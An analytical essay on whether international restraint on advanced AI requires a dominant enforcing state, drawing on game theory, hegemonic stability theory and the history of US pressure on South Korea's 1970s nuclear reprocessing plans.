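# Does international AI restraint require a dominant enforcer?

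## What is restraint, and who could enforce it?

Restraint is a state's choice not to build or use a technology that it could build or use. Germany, Japan and Sweden, for example, had the industry and scientists to make nuclear weapons decades ago, but none of them has any. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a similar choice about superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The institute wants a prohibition to last until the public supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it is safe (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

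States could agree to cap the compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres) used to train a single model, ban particular capabilities, or require developers to pass safety tests before release. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers build stronger models with the same chips. The form of restraint affects enforcement, since inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can establish what a model is able to do.

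Something has to hold states to a rule. One long-standing view is that this takes a dominant state, often called a hegemon, that is strong enough to make others comply and willing to take on the burden of doing so. If that is right, an AI agreement between the United States and China is unlikely to work, because neither can compel the other, and people who want restraint might do better to help one side gain a commanding lead first. But if restraint doesn't require a dominant enforcer, waiting for one wastes years the rivals could have spent bargaining, and the contest for dominance may cause the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

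### Why states that want restraint may still race

Suppose two states, A and B, can each build a dangerous technology or hold back. Each state thinks the best outcome is that neither builds, and the worst is that it holds back while the other builds. The payoffs below range from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 1, B: 3 |
| **A builds** | A: 3, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

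Robert Jervis's classic article on arms competition, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), uses this ranking. Jervis took it from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post, and each may be tempted to chase a rabbit. Game theorists also call the stag hunt a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes: both sides hold back, or both build. If A is sure that B will hold back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by building, so it holds back. If A is sure that B will build, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back, so it builds.

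Most governments are sure of neither. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If lone restraint is ruinous, with a payoff of −5 instead of the table's 1, A still gets 4 from mutual restraint, its best outcome, but it needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will hold back. This is why Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited did more than anything else to drive the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

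Governments sometimes overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis reprinted a British army memorandum of March 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared three outcomes (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build) and favoured building, but he did not list the outcome in which neither built.

Several writers on AI have used the trust dilemma to argue for optimism. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence threatens every racer with war, loss of control of the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They conclude that mutual restraint is worth so much more than a race that states could accept quite imperfect checks on one another. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for lone restraint.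 With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. But this threshold depends heavily on the small gap between the payoffs for a mutual race and for lone restraint. A government that rated lone restraint at −20, because it expected its rival to use superintelligence to subjugate it, would need a chance of nearly three in four.

The prospects for restraint are worse if building alone is the best outcome, so that the 3 in the table becomes a 5. Each state then does better by building whatever the other does (5 against 4, or 2 against 1), and trusting the other side to hold back doesn't help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the way out is to change the payoffs. If an outside power could reliably impose a penalty of 2 on any state that built, building alone would be worth 3 and building together 0, so each state would do better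 to hold back whatever the other did. A dominant enforcer could impose that penalty, and much of the dispute is about whether anything else can.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on what governments believe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give the condition as a formula in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Let *A* be the value of developing the technology first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x* be the chance that a cautious state still comes first when its rival rushes, and *c* the harm that a rushed system does to both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Suppose *x* is 0.3 and being first is worth 10 more than being second. Rushing then gains a state 2, so if the shared harm is larger than 2, the race is a trust dilemma instead. *The AI race is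 not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the threshold as a probability. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is above 10%.

The modelers chose the payoffs in these models, so the results are not evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing think. The models also tend to treat the two sides as equals. Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead and find another possible outcome, which they call Subversion, in which the leading state fears catastrophe enough to pause while the trailing state races to overtake it. Reassuring both sides would not solve that problem, because the trailing state is not racing out of fear that its rival will cheat.

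### Agreeing, detecting, responding

Enforcing an agreement involves three jobs. States have to agree on a rule, someone has to detect violations, and someone has to respond in a way that makes states expect to lose more than they gain by breaking the rule.

The tasks depend on one another. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from cheating as a condition for cooperation, separate from what the parties want. Abraham and colleagues add that a threat to punish is empty if nobody can see the offence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows, in a model of a pause between two AI powers, that discovering a secret project deters it only while the other side still has time to catch up. For AI, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides detection into stopping anyone from acquiring chips outside the control system, finding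 the chips already outside it, and keeping the chips inside it from escaping.

A dominant enforcer could in principle write the rule, detect violations with its own intelligence services and punish offenders itself. Under reciprocal verification, each party can check the others and will stop complying if they cheat, which ends the deal. Joint enforcement falls between these two, with two or more strong states, possibly rivals, together pressing others to comply. An international agency usually does little beyond detecting violations.

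It also matters whom the rule binds. Nonproliferation means keeping a weapon from states that do not have it, while arms control means that states accept limits on a weapon they already have. Gan notes that the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. In the nuclear case, the main parties were two superpowers that could not coerce each other without unacceptable losses. Nonproliferation more often involves strong states constraining weak ones, which makes a dominant enforcer possible. Success at one does not imply success at the other. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk*, contrasts the limited spread of nuclear weapons to new countries with the growth of the existing arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 warheads when the Cold War ended. An AI treaty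 might need both. A cap that Washington and Beijing accepted for themselves would be arms control, and their efforts to stop third countries from training the same models would be nonproliferation.

### Bomb fuel and the nuclear bargain

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fuel, which is either enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5% for most power stations and to around 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium absorbs neutrons. To use it, a state must chemically separate it from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

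The type of reactor affects how easily a state can get plutonium. A heavy-water reactor uses water with a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs few neutrons, so it can run on natural uranium and its owner needs no enrichment plant. Many designs also let operators refuel while the reactor is running, so they can remove fuel early, when its plutonium is best suited to weapons. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water and needs enriched fuel, which for years only a few countries sold. Most designs must shut down for refuelling, which inspectors can easily notice. A client state (one that depends on a stronger state for its defence) that bought light-water reactors therefore gave its fuel supplier leverage over it. One that bought a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant was closer to being able to build a bomb, even if it said it only wanted electricity.

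The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) set up a bargain around these materials. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I bars them from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone (*Text of the NPT*, IAEA Bulletin, 1985). Under Articles II and III, the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

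vLex's encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that safeguards apply only to the states without weapons, which makes the bargain lopsided. Even those safeguards have gaps. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a government declares which sites and materials the IAEA may inspect, and Robichaud describes how Iraq hid a weapons programme this way until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, which 140 states have accepted. A member may still legally enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium, and may leave the treaty on three months' notice. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. The treaty therefore provides a rule and the IAEA some of the detection, but any response is up to states.

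### Four explanations for nine nuclear states

In the early 1960s few experts expected the number of nuclear powers to stay small. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, President Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number might grow from 4 to 10 by 1970, and to 15 or 20 by 1975. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had recently sent him a secret study that forecast eight new nuclear powers within a decade. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might follow. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear powers today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

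The difference between the forecasts and the outcome can't all be attributed to enforcement, because some of those states may never have wanted the bomb, and the forecasters tended to assume that any country able to build one would. The useful evidence comes from the states, about a dozen by Robichaud's count, that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards. There are four competing explanations for why some of these states stopped.

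| Explanation | Why the state held back | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state threatened to impose a cost or withdraw a benefit | Leaders stop soon after a specific threat, against their own wishes, and try again when the threat fades |
| Security guarantee | A stronger state promised to defend it, sometimes with nuclear weapons | Interest in the bomb rises when the protector wavers and falls when it recommits |
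| Reciprocal verification | Rivals held back too, and each could check the others | Leaders make their own restraint conditional on that of others, accept inspection in exchange, and reconsider if others cheat |
| Domestic choice | Leaders or voters judged the bomb not worth having | The programme ends after an argument at home about cost, strategy or morality, with no decisive outside threat or promise |

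The explanations overlap, and the first two are the hardest to distinguish. Robichaud describes Cold War alliances as transactional, in that a state that wanted NATO or the Soviet Union to protect it had to give up its nuclear ambitions. An American promise to defend an ally is a guarantee, while a warning that American troops will leave if the ally keeps reprocessing is coercion, which has force only because the guarantee came first. Evidence that a protected state stopped its programme therefore doesn't show whether the guarantee or the threat caused it to stop. The order of events helps, as do records of what each side said in private, because a government that gives in to a threat has good reason to tell its public that it chose freely.

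The effect of threats is also hard to measure. A threat that works perfectly is never carried out, and a state that expects punishment may never start a programme, which makes it look like a state that had no interest in one. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we observe are not typical of all cases, and it can make coercion look weaker than it was. Domestic choice, by contrast, can be overstated, because researchers may use it to explain any case in which they found no outside pressure. It therefore needs its own evidence, such as minutes, budgets, party disputes, or signs that officers preferred to spend the money on aircraft.

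Robichaud himself thinks that guarantees, controls and pressure reinforced one another, but that the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of them. In the table's terms, a norm works mostly through domestic choice, by making the weapon look useless or shameful to the people who would order it. It may also help other states unite against an offender.

The four explanations differ in whether restraint needs a dominant enforcer. Coercion usually needs a state much stronger than its target. A security guarantee needs a strong protector, but that protector need not dominate its own rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, each held back their own allies. Reciprocal verification and domestic choice do not need a dominant state. Cases in which Washington forced an ally to stop pursuing the bomb show that a dominant power can be enough, but not that restraint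 requires one, since another route might have worked. A single state that had the means and good reason to build the bomb, but stopped without being threatened or protected, would be direct evidence against the requirement.

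## Why might restraint need a dominant power, and why might it not?

The idea that order among states needs one dominant power comes from the study of the world economy. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so severe partly because no country took charge. According to a review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, he thought such a country should have kept its market open to goods nobody else would buy, lent more abroad in bad times, and acted as lender of last resort in a panic. By 1929 Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was able to but unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer—one stabilizer".

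Political scientists generalised this into hegemonic stability theory. Its main claim, according to Webb and Krasner's *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989), is that the world economy is most likely to be open and stable when a single state dominates it. The evidence came mostly from the periods of British dominance in the late nineteenth century and American dominance in the middle of the twentieth.

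### Who pays for enforcement

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) explain in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that Kindleberger relied on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective goods. A collective good benefits every member of a group, including those who did not help provide it. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons looks like one. If one state prevents another from building the bomb, all the neighbours are safer whether or not they helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to others.

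Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, worked out when one member of a group will provide a collective good alone. Let *V* be the gain to the whole group, *C* the total cost, and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to that member. The member has reason to bear the whole cost if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*, that is, if its own gain exceeds the total cost.

Suppose enforcing a ban on some weapon costs 12 and is worth 24 in total to the states that want it. A state will pay for enforcement alone only if its own gain is more than 12. If a dominant state gains 20 and two small allies gain 2 each, the dominant state gains enough to pay alone. If three equal states gain 8 each, none of them does.

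| Who pays the 12 | What each state ends up with |
|---|---|
| The dominant state, alone | Dominant state 8, each small ally 2 |
| One of the three equals, alone | Payer −4, the other two 8 each |
| Two of the three equals, 6 each | Payers 2 each, the third 8 |
| All three equals, 4 each | 4 each |
| Nobody | 0 each |

So two of the three equals can enforce the ban and both come out ahead, while the third benefits without contributing. They may still fail to do it, because each would rather be the third state, and if each waits for the other two, nobody enforces the ban. Olson called a group "privileged" if some member would provide the shared benefit alone, and "intermediate" if none would but each member's contribution still makes a visible difference to the others. He thought the outcome in an intermediate group was indeterminate. Its members also have to negotiate a deal, which a lone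 enforcer doesn't. Here the two enforcers gain only 4 between them, so a negotiation that took more than that would leave them with no gain.

The dominant state also has a grievance, because it bears the entire cost of enforcement while its two allies pay nothing and together receive a sixth of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he explained why the great find it hard to escape. If the dominant state threatens to stop enforcing unless its allies contribute, they have little reason to believe it, because it would lose a net 8 while each ally would lose 2.

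Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory assumes that the issues are public goods and that states cannot supply them by acting together. The example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose the dominant state declines, so that its gain from the ban falls from 20 to 10 while each ally's rises to 7. No state will now pay for the ban alone, but the former hegemon and one ally could split the cost, paying 7 and 5. The former hegemon would come out 3 ahead and the ally 2 ahead. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, expected transitions of this kind, in which governments would gradually focus less on what the hegemon will do and more on how several sizeable states react. He thought a small number of states could manage it if they watched one another closely.

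The assumption about public goods is also doubtful. Everyone may benefit from having fewer nuclear states, but a protector can often withhold protection from a particular ally, and a supplier can withhold reactor fuel. This gives a strong state bargaining power, although how much depends on geography. Stone and colleagues note that France lost little security when President de Gaulle pulled it out of NATO's military cooperation, because it lay behind the front line and its allies could not feasibly stop shielding it. A state on the front line has far more to lose, because its protector could leave it to face the enemy alone.

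Snidal also distinguished a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one. A benevolent hegemon supplies the good itself and lets others enjoy it, while a coercive one makes others comply or contribute, much as a government collects taxes. In nuclear history, a security guarantee resembles benevolent hegemony, and a threat to remove troops or cut off fuel resembles coercive hegemony.

### Rules that outlast their makers

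Keohane accepted that American dominance helped to create the main post-war economic institutions, including the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules of world trade. But he denied that these institutions had to decay along with American dominance. Common rules are hard to set up because governments must bargain without knowing whether the others will keep their word. Once the rules exist, officials meet regularly, see one another's documents and learn what the other side is likely to do, so further agreements are easier to reach. A government that dislikes some of the rules therefore has to weigh them against the difficulty of starting again. Keohane drew a parallel with Oliver Williamson's model of collusion, in which conditions have to be much better for firms to begin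 colluding than to continue.

Keohane found some evidence in the 1970s that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline. American dominance weakened, and governments did protect their steel and textile makers. But the volume of the industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and in all other years it grew faster than their economies. He had less evidence that institutions can begin without a hegemon. His example was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo. Yet he listed the solidity of American alliances among the reasons for founding it, so the example does little to rule out a role for the dominant power.

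The same difficulty affects the trade figures. Keohane's main cases were rich market economies, most of them under American military protection, and a trade war among allies is much less dangerous than an enemy's secret weapons programme. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalls arguing in 1984 that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules. But the Soviet collapse seven years later left it with no equal, so the following decades are a poor test of cooperation without a dominant power.

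Stone and colleagues call hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited" and report that tests of it on trade gave mixed results. They are more cautious about security, noting that scholars dispute whether one state's dominance prevents major wars but that some statistical work supports the link. Neither the trade research nor the security research settles whether restraint in weapons needs an enforcer.

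### When reciprocity is enough

Without a dominant power, the parties have to punish cheating themselves. They can't do this in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and each does better to cheat. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist on whom Keohane relied, showed that repeated play changes this. The tit-for-tat strategy, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, does well in many settings if the players care enough about the future.

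The condition is easiest to derive for a harsher strategy, in which a state holds back until it catches its rival cheating and then races for good. It has five ingredients:

- *R* is what a state gets in each period of mutual restraint.
- *T* is what it gets in each period when it cheats and its rival has not yet noticed.
- *P* is what it gets in each period of open racing. *T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*.
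- *d*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is low for an impatient government, or for one that expects the relationship to end soon.
- *k* is the number of periods before the rival notices the cheating and responds.

A state that always holds back gets *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, which adds up to [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* *d*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when *R* is at least *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* *d*ᵏ. Rearranged, this gives

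*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is what a government gains by cheating in each period before discovery, and the bottom is how far its payoff drops once its rival responds. If *R* is 3, *T* is 5 and *P* is 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival notices after one period, *d* must be at least 0.5, so even a government that values next period's benefits half as much as this period's will hold back. If the rival takes four periods to notice, *d* must be at least about 0.84, and if it takes ten, about 0.93. A government with a *d* of 0.9 will therefore hold back if it expects discovery within six periods, but will cheat if it expects discovery to take seven.

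Slow detection can therefore end restraint even if both governments' preferences stay the same. An inspectorate with no power to punish can also help, simply by making *k* smaller. Stone and colleagues model institutions as an investment that speeds up the game, so that states spot violations earlier and organise a response sooner. In 1985 Axelrod and Keohane listed quick feedback about others' actions among the conditions that make the future affect present choices.

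Honest states need inspection too. Keohane cites Thomas Schelling's 1960 discussion of how Americans could convince the Russians that they were not planning a surprise attack. Schelling saw that telling the truth would not be enough without some way to verify where forces were.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which makes reciprocity look easier to sustain than it is. A state that followed the harsh strategy would end the deal for good over a single misread satellite photograph. Milder responses avoid that but punish cheating less, so *d* has to be higher to deter it.

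### Strong enough to cheat

A state that can make others obey a rule can usually break the rule itself. John Conybeare argued in 1984 that a dominant power may have the greatest incentive to exploit weaker countries. Joanne Gowa replied that concern for its long-run reputation could stop it from doing so. On her account, a dominant power's good behaviour depends on repeated dealings with other countries, which are also supposed to make restraint possible without a dominant power.

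American conduct gives some support to both views. During and just after the Second World War, Keohane writes, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its grip on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the world economy. Washington then spent some years following the monetary rules it had sponsored, even when they constrained it, but broke them unilaterally in August 1971. A dominant enforcer of AI restraint might likewise hold others to a ban while keeping the weapon itself, as the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states have done, or excuse a useful ally. Each exemption gives other states a reason to doubt that the rule is about safety.

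A dominant power may also lead a smaller coalition. In a model by Stone and colleagues, a very large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller one forms a broad coalition whose members contribute little. Participation generally rises as the leading state weakens. The model's states are hypothetical, but the trade-off is a real problem for a weapons ban, because a demanding agreement achieves little if the country most tempted to build the weapon stays out.

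### Violations that cannot be undone

Reciprocity can also fail if cheating brings a lasting advantage. In the formula, both sides return to an even race worth *P* once the rival discovers the cheating, so the head start has no lasting value. If the cheat instead keeps an advantage worth *W* in every period after discovery, *W* replaces *P*, and *d*ᵏ must be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *W*). If *W* is 2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to two-thirds. If *W* is 3, as good as mutual restraint, the threshold is 1, and no government meets it however fast its rival detects the violation. The victim can still race in response, but that leaves the cheat no worse off than mutual restraint would.

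For most of the nuclear age, a first bomb was not decisive in this sense, because a threatened rival could build its own or rely on an ally's for protection. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest would consider AI decisive.

Reciprocity also works poorly when many states are party to a deal. If one small country cheats, the others could respond by building the bomb themselves, but that would also punish the states that kept their word. Keohane's answer was to link issues. In his example, a government would like to protect its makers of nuts and bolts but keeps to the trade rules because it wants foreign markets to stay open to its semiconductors. In the nuclear case, governments could respond by cutting off trade, loans or reactor sales, but somebody has to organise this and bear the burden, which brings back the problem of the three equal states.

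### What nuclear history should look like

The coercive version of hegemonic stability theory predicts that restraint followed American threats, and the benevolent version predicts that it followed American protection. Olson's reasoning also implies that the United States tolerated violations when it stood to lose more than it gained by enforcing.

On Snidal's reasoning, two strong states could enforce restraint together, so enforcement should have been most effective when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it, even though neither could dominate the other. Many weaker states should have benefited while contributing little. Keohane's argument implies that the NPT and its inspections should have survived large changes in the balance of power that produced them. If the repeated-game condition is a fair guide, rivals of equal strength should have limited the weapons they could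 count from outside and kept competing in whatever they could not see.

These predictions concern states that would build the weapon if they could get away with it. Where leaders decided that the bomb would leave them worse off even if nobody objected, *T* is smaller than *R*, and restraint should appear without an enforcer, inspectors or a bargain with a rival.

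## Did American pressure stop South Korea and Taiwan?

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan each faced a hostile neighbour, depended on the United States for their defence, and began work that could have led to a nuclear weapon. Neither has one today. If a dominant state can force restraint on anyone, it should be able to force it on allies like these. Declassified papers show much of what American officials threatened and how the two governments answered. The allies' side is harder to reconstruct. Nobody is sure what became of South Korean president Park Chung-hee's papers after his death, so historians rely on interviews and on what he and his ministers told Americans.

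### Park's doubts about American protection

Under the Nixon Doctrine, announced in 1969, the United States would keep its treaty commitments in Asia but expected its allies to provide most of the soldiers for their own defence. In 1971 Washington applied the policy to South Korea by withdrawing about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. State Department historians judge that this did limited damage to goodwill, but Park Chung Hee, a general who had ruled since the early 1960s, took it much harder. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr 2017), an annotated collection of declassified documents, cites research by Se Young Jang that calls the decision a major catalyst for Park's turn towards nuclear weapons. Park had sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, but he concluded that the United States might still abandon him if its wider interests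 required it.

Other events fed the same fear. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon 2011), which draws on a CIA report of June 1978, starts with January 1968, when North Korean commandos raided the presidential residence and, within days, North Korea seized an American ship, the *Pueblo*. The United States did not retaliate, and it took no military action the next year when North Korea attacked an American spy plane. Nixon then opened relations with China without consulting Park. In February 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told South Korea's foreign minister that the country basically had to build up its own forces and rely on itself.

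In December 1974 Park authorised the design of a nuclear weapon under a secret programme called Project 890. According to a report that reached Kissinger the month before, Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. That deadline looks unrealistic. American analysts first thought that South Korea could have a device by 1980, but soon afterwards estimated that it could take up to ten years. The CIA later found that the warhead design team of about fifty people had made little progress because of squabbling and incompetence. The missile team, which had more than 250 people by mid-1976, made more progress.

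South Korea also had no fuel for a bomb. To get it, Park's government agreed to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from the French firm Saint-Gobain. South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued in October 1975 that the plant was too small to produce weapons material. American officials replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation. The IAEA counts that as enough for two bombs. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating".

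### A legal plant that Washington would not accept

The NPT did not prohibit South Korea from buying the plant, since members may reprocess plutonium under safeguards. South Korea had ratified the treaty in April 1975, largely because Canada made this a condition of selling it a heavy-water reactor. That summer Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff wrote to Kissinger, who was now also secretary of state. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, they asked him whether to keep pressing South Korea to give up the plant or to rely on the NPT, IAEA safeguards and the export rules that the main nuclear suppliers were then negotiating in London.

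There was a good case for relying on the rules. South Korea had just accepted what Lodal and Elliott called a "tortured interpretation" of its nuclear agreement with the United States, which gave Washington a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. Seoul had given Canada similar assurances. In an earlier draft, Lodal and Elliott had suggested waiting, since South Korea might defer its plans without further pressure if it could not reprocess American or Canadian fuel.

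The case against relying on South Korea's signed undertakings was that its neighbours would still assume it was building a bomb, and that some members of Congress saw such undertakings as mere "paper assurances". But Lodal and Elliott warned that even if pressure worked, South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting the bomb, and could later find another supplier or build a plant itself.

Kissinger chose pressure in August, and his officials were now enforcing a stricter rule than the NPT contained. South Korean nuclear scientists questioned whether Washington could bar them from a legitimate part of the nuclear power industry. Ministers pointed out that Japan was buying a much larger French plant and had not even ratified the NPT. The American ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, replied that Japan was "not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone that divides Korea. Myron Kratzer, a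 State Department official, told a South Korean visitor that the quality of the safeguards did not matter, because Washington objected to having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all.

Officials at the State Department (1975) paired the demand with an offer to discuss South Korea's civilian reprocessing needs and assist its nuclear power programme if it cancelled. Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong refused on 8 September and again on 23 October.

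### How far the threat went

After the second refusal, Kissinger's advisers had to decide how hard to push. Habib and Lord (1975) told him in *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum of 18 November, that South Korea's leaders were partly bluffing and expected Washington to back down.

One option was to accept the plant under American inspection, as South Korea had offered. The memorandum's drafters recalled that the United States had once inspected Israel's reactor at Dimona, but gave up after Israeli restrictions badly weakened the visits. They also saw that South Korea could later abandon the constraints. Only a continued American military presence might deter it, so American troops would have to stay indefinitely. Sneider preferred to ask Park for a two- or three-year moratorium while acknowledging, at least implicitly, that Park might want a weapon later. Habib and Lord opposed this because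 it would seem to condone the weapons plan and might invite blackmail whenever Washington considered removing troops.

Habib and Lord recommended a more specific threat. If South Korea went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in export credits for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor. It would also refuse permission to reprocess American fuel and warn that future government nuclear cooperation was in doubt. They ruled out breaking existing contracts, ending private nuclear trade, and "threats to our political and security relationship".

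The threat to withdraw the credits was believable because it would cost the United States a reactor sale at most, and Congressional committees had already warned that they were unlikely to approve the money unless South Korea cancelled the plant. A threat to withdraw protection would have been more frightening but also riskier, because carrying it out would have given Park his best reason to build the bomb. In June 1975 he had told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) treats that interview as a turning point in American pressure.

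The threat widened in December, though only in vague terms. Philip Habib and Lord's plan already allowed Sneider to say that cancelling the plant was important for the overall relationship. Sneider spoke to the prime minister on 8 December. Habib, who was visiting Seoul, then saw Park but brought up the plant afterwards with Park's secretary-general, according to the embassy cable *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (State Department, 1975). On 10 December, Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

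Nine days later, in a cable with the same title, the State Department instructed Sneider to go directly to Park if no positive answer came. He was to ask whether South Korea would risk both the offer of nuclear help and the "mutuality of interest" between the two countries, a phrase broad enough to include the alliance. Kissinger's officials worried that South Korea was stalling to extract larger commitments, and they wanted a decision before discussing details.

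Hayes and Moon go further, writing that senior South Korean officials heard directly from Americans that the programme threatened the alliance. But they tie this to Park's suspension of the whole weapons programme in December 1976, so it is unclear whether anyone had been so blunt when he cancelled the French plant eleven months earlier. None of the 1975 papers includes an order to threaten a troop withdrawal. The most we can conclude is that by mid-December 1975 Sneider had instructions to put the whole relationship in doubt without naming what South Korea would lose.

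### Why Washington needed Canada and France

The American and Canadian vetoes covered fuel from American and Canadian reactors. South Korean and French officials were also discussing the sale of French reactors, whose spent fuel would have escaped both vetoes (Lord and Miller 1975, *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*). French reactors would also have weakened the American threat to refuse financing for Kori-2, because South Korea could have bought from France instead. Something similar had recently happened in Brazil, where American manufacturers lost the market partly because Washington opposed selling the reprocessing technology that West Germany was willing to supply.

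French officials said that they would not object to South Korea cancelling the contract if Saint-Gobain recovered the roughly $4 million it had spent, and one of them remarked that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". But Lodal and Elliott could find no reasonable way to pay this sum, since Congress would think that the administration was buying the French off. In December, American officials told France that South Korea had a secret weapons programme and asked it not to hurry the contract, but they did not formally ask it to cancel. Kissinger also assured Sneider that he was not trying to push French companies out of the rest of South Korea's nuclear market.

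Canada did more, and it had its own reasons to be strict, apart from American requests. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied, and Canadian members of parliament were already asking questions about the French plant. In December 1975 American officials asked Canada to demand the plant's cancellation too and to consider using its reactor sales and credits as leverage.

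Seoul faced a deadline because its reactor contract with Canada was due for signature on 26 January 1976. On 14 January, Sneider described a talk with Deputy Prime Minister Nam in a cable that the State Department (1976) relayed to Ottawa. Nam worried that Canada might refuse to sign if the French deal had not been cancelled, and he warned that the presidential office would blame the United States. He said that the government had come a "long way" towards cancelling, but still wanted assurances about American help and more than one round of talks. Sneider replied that a visit by American officials on 22 January should be enough, and that there would be no further discussions until South Korea had decided to cancel.

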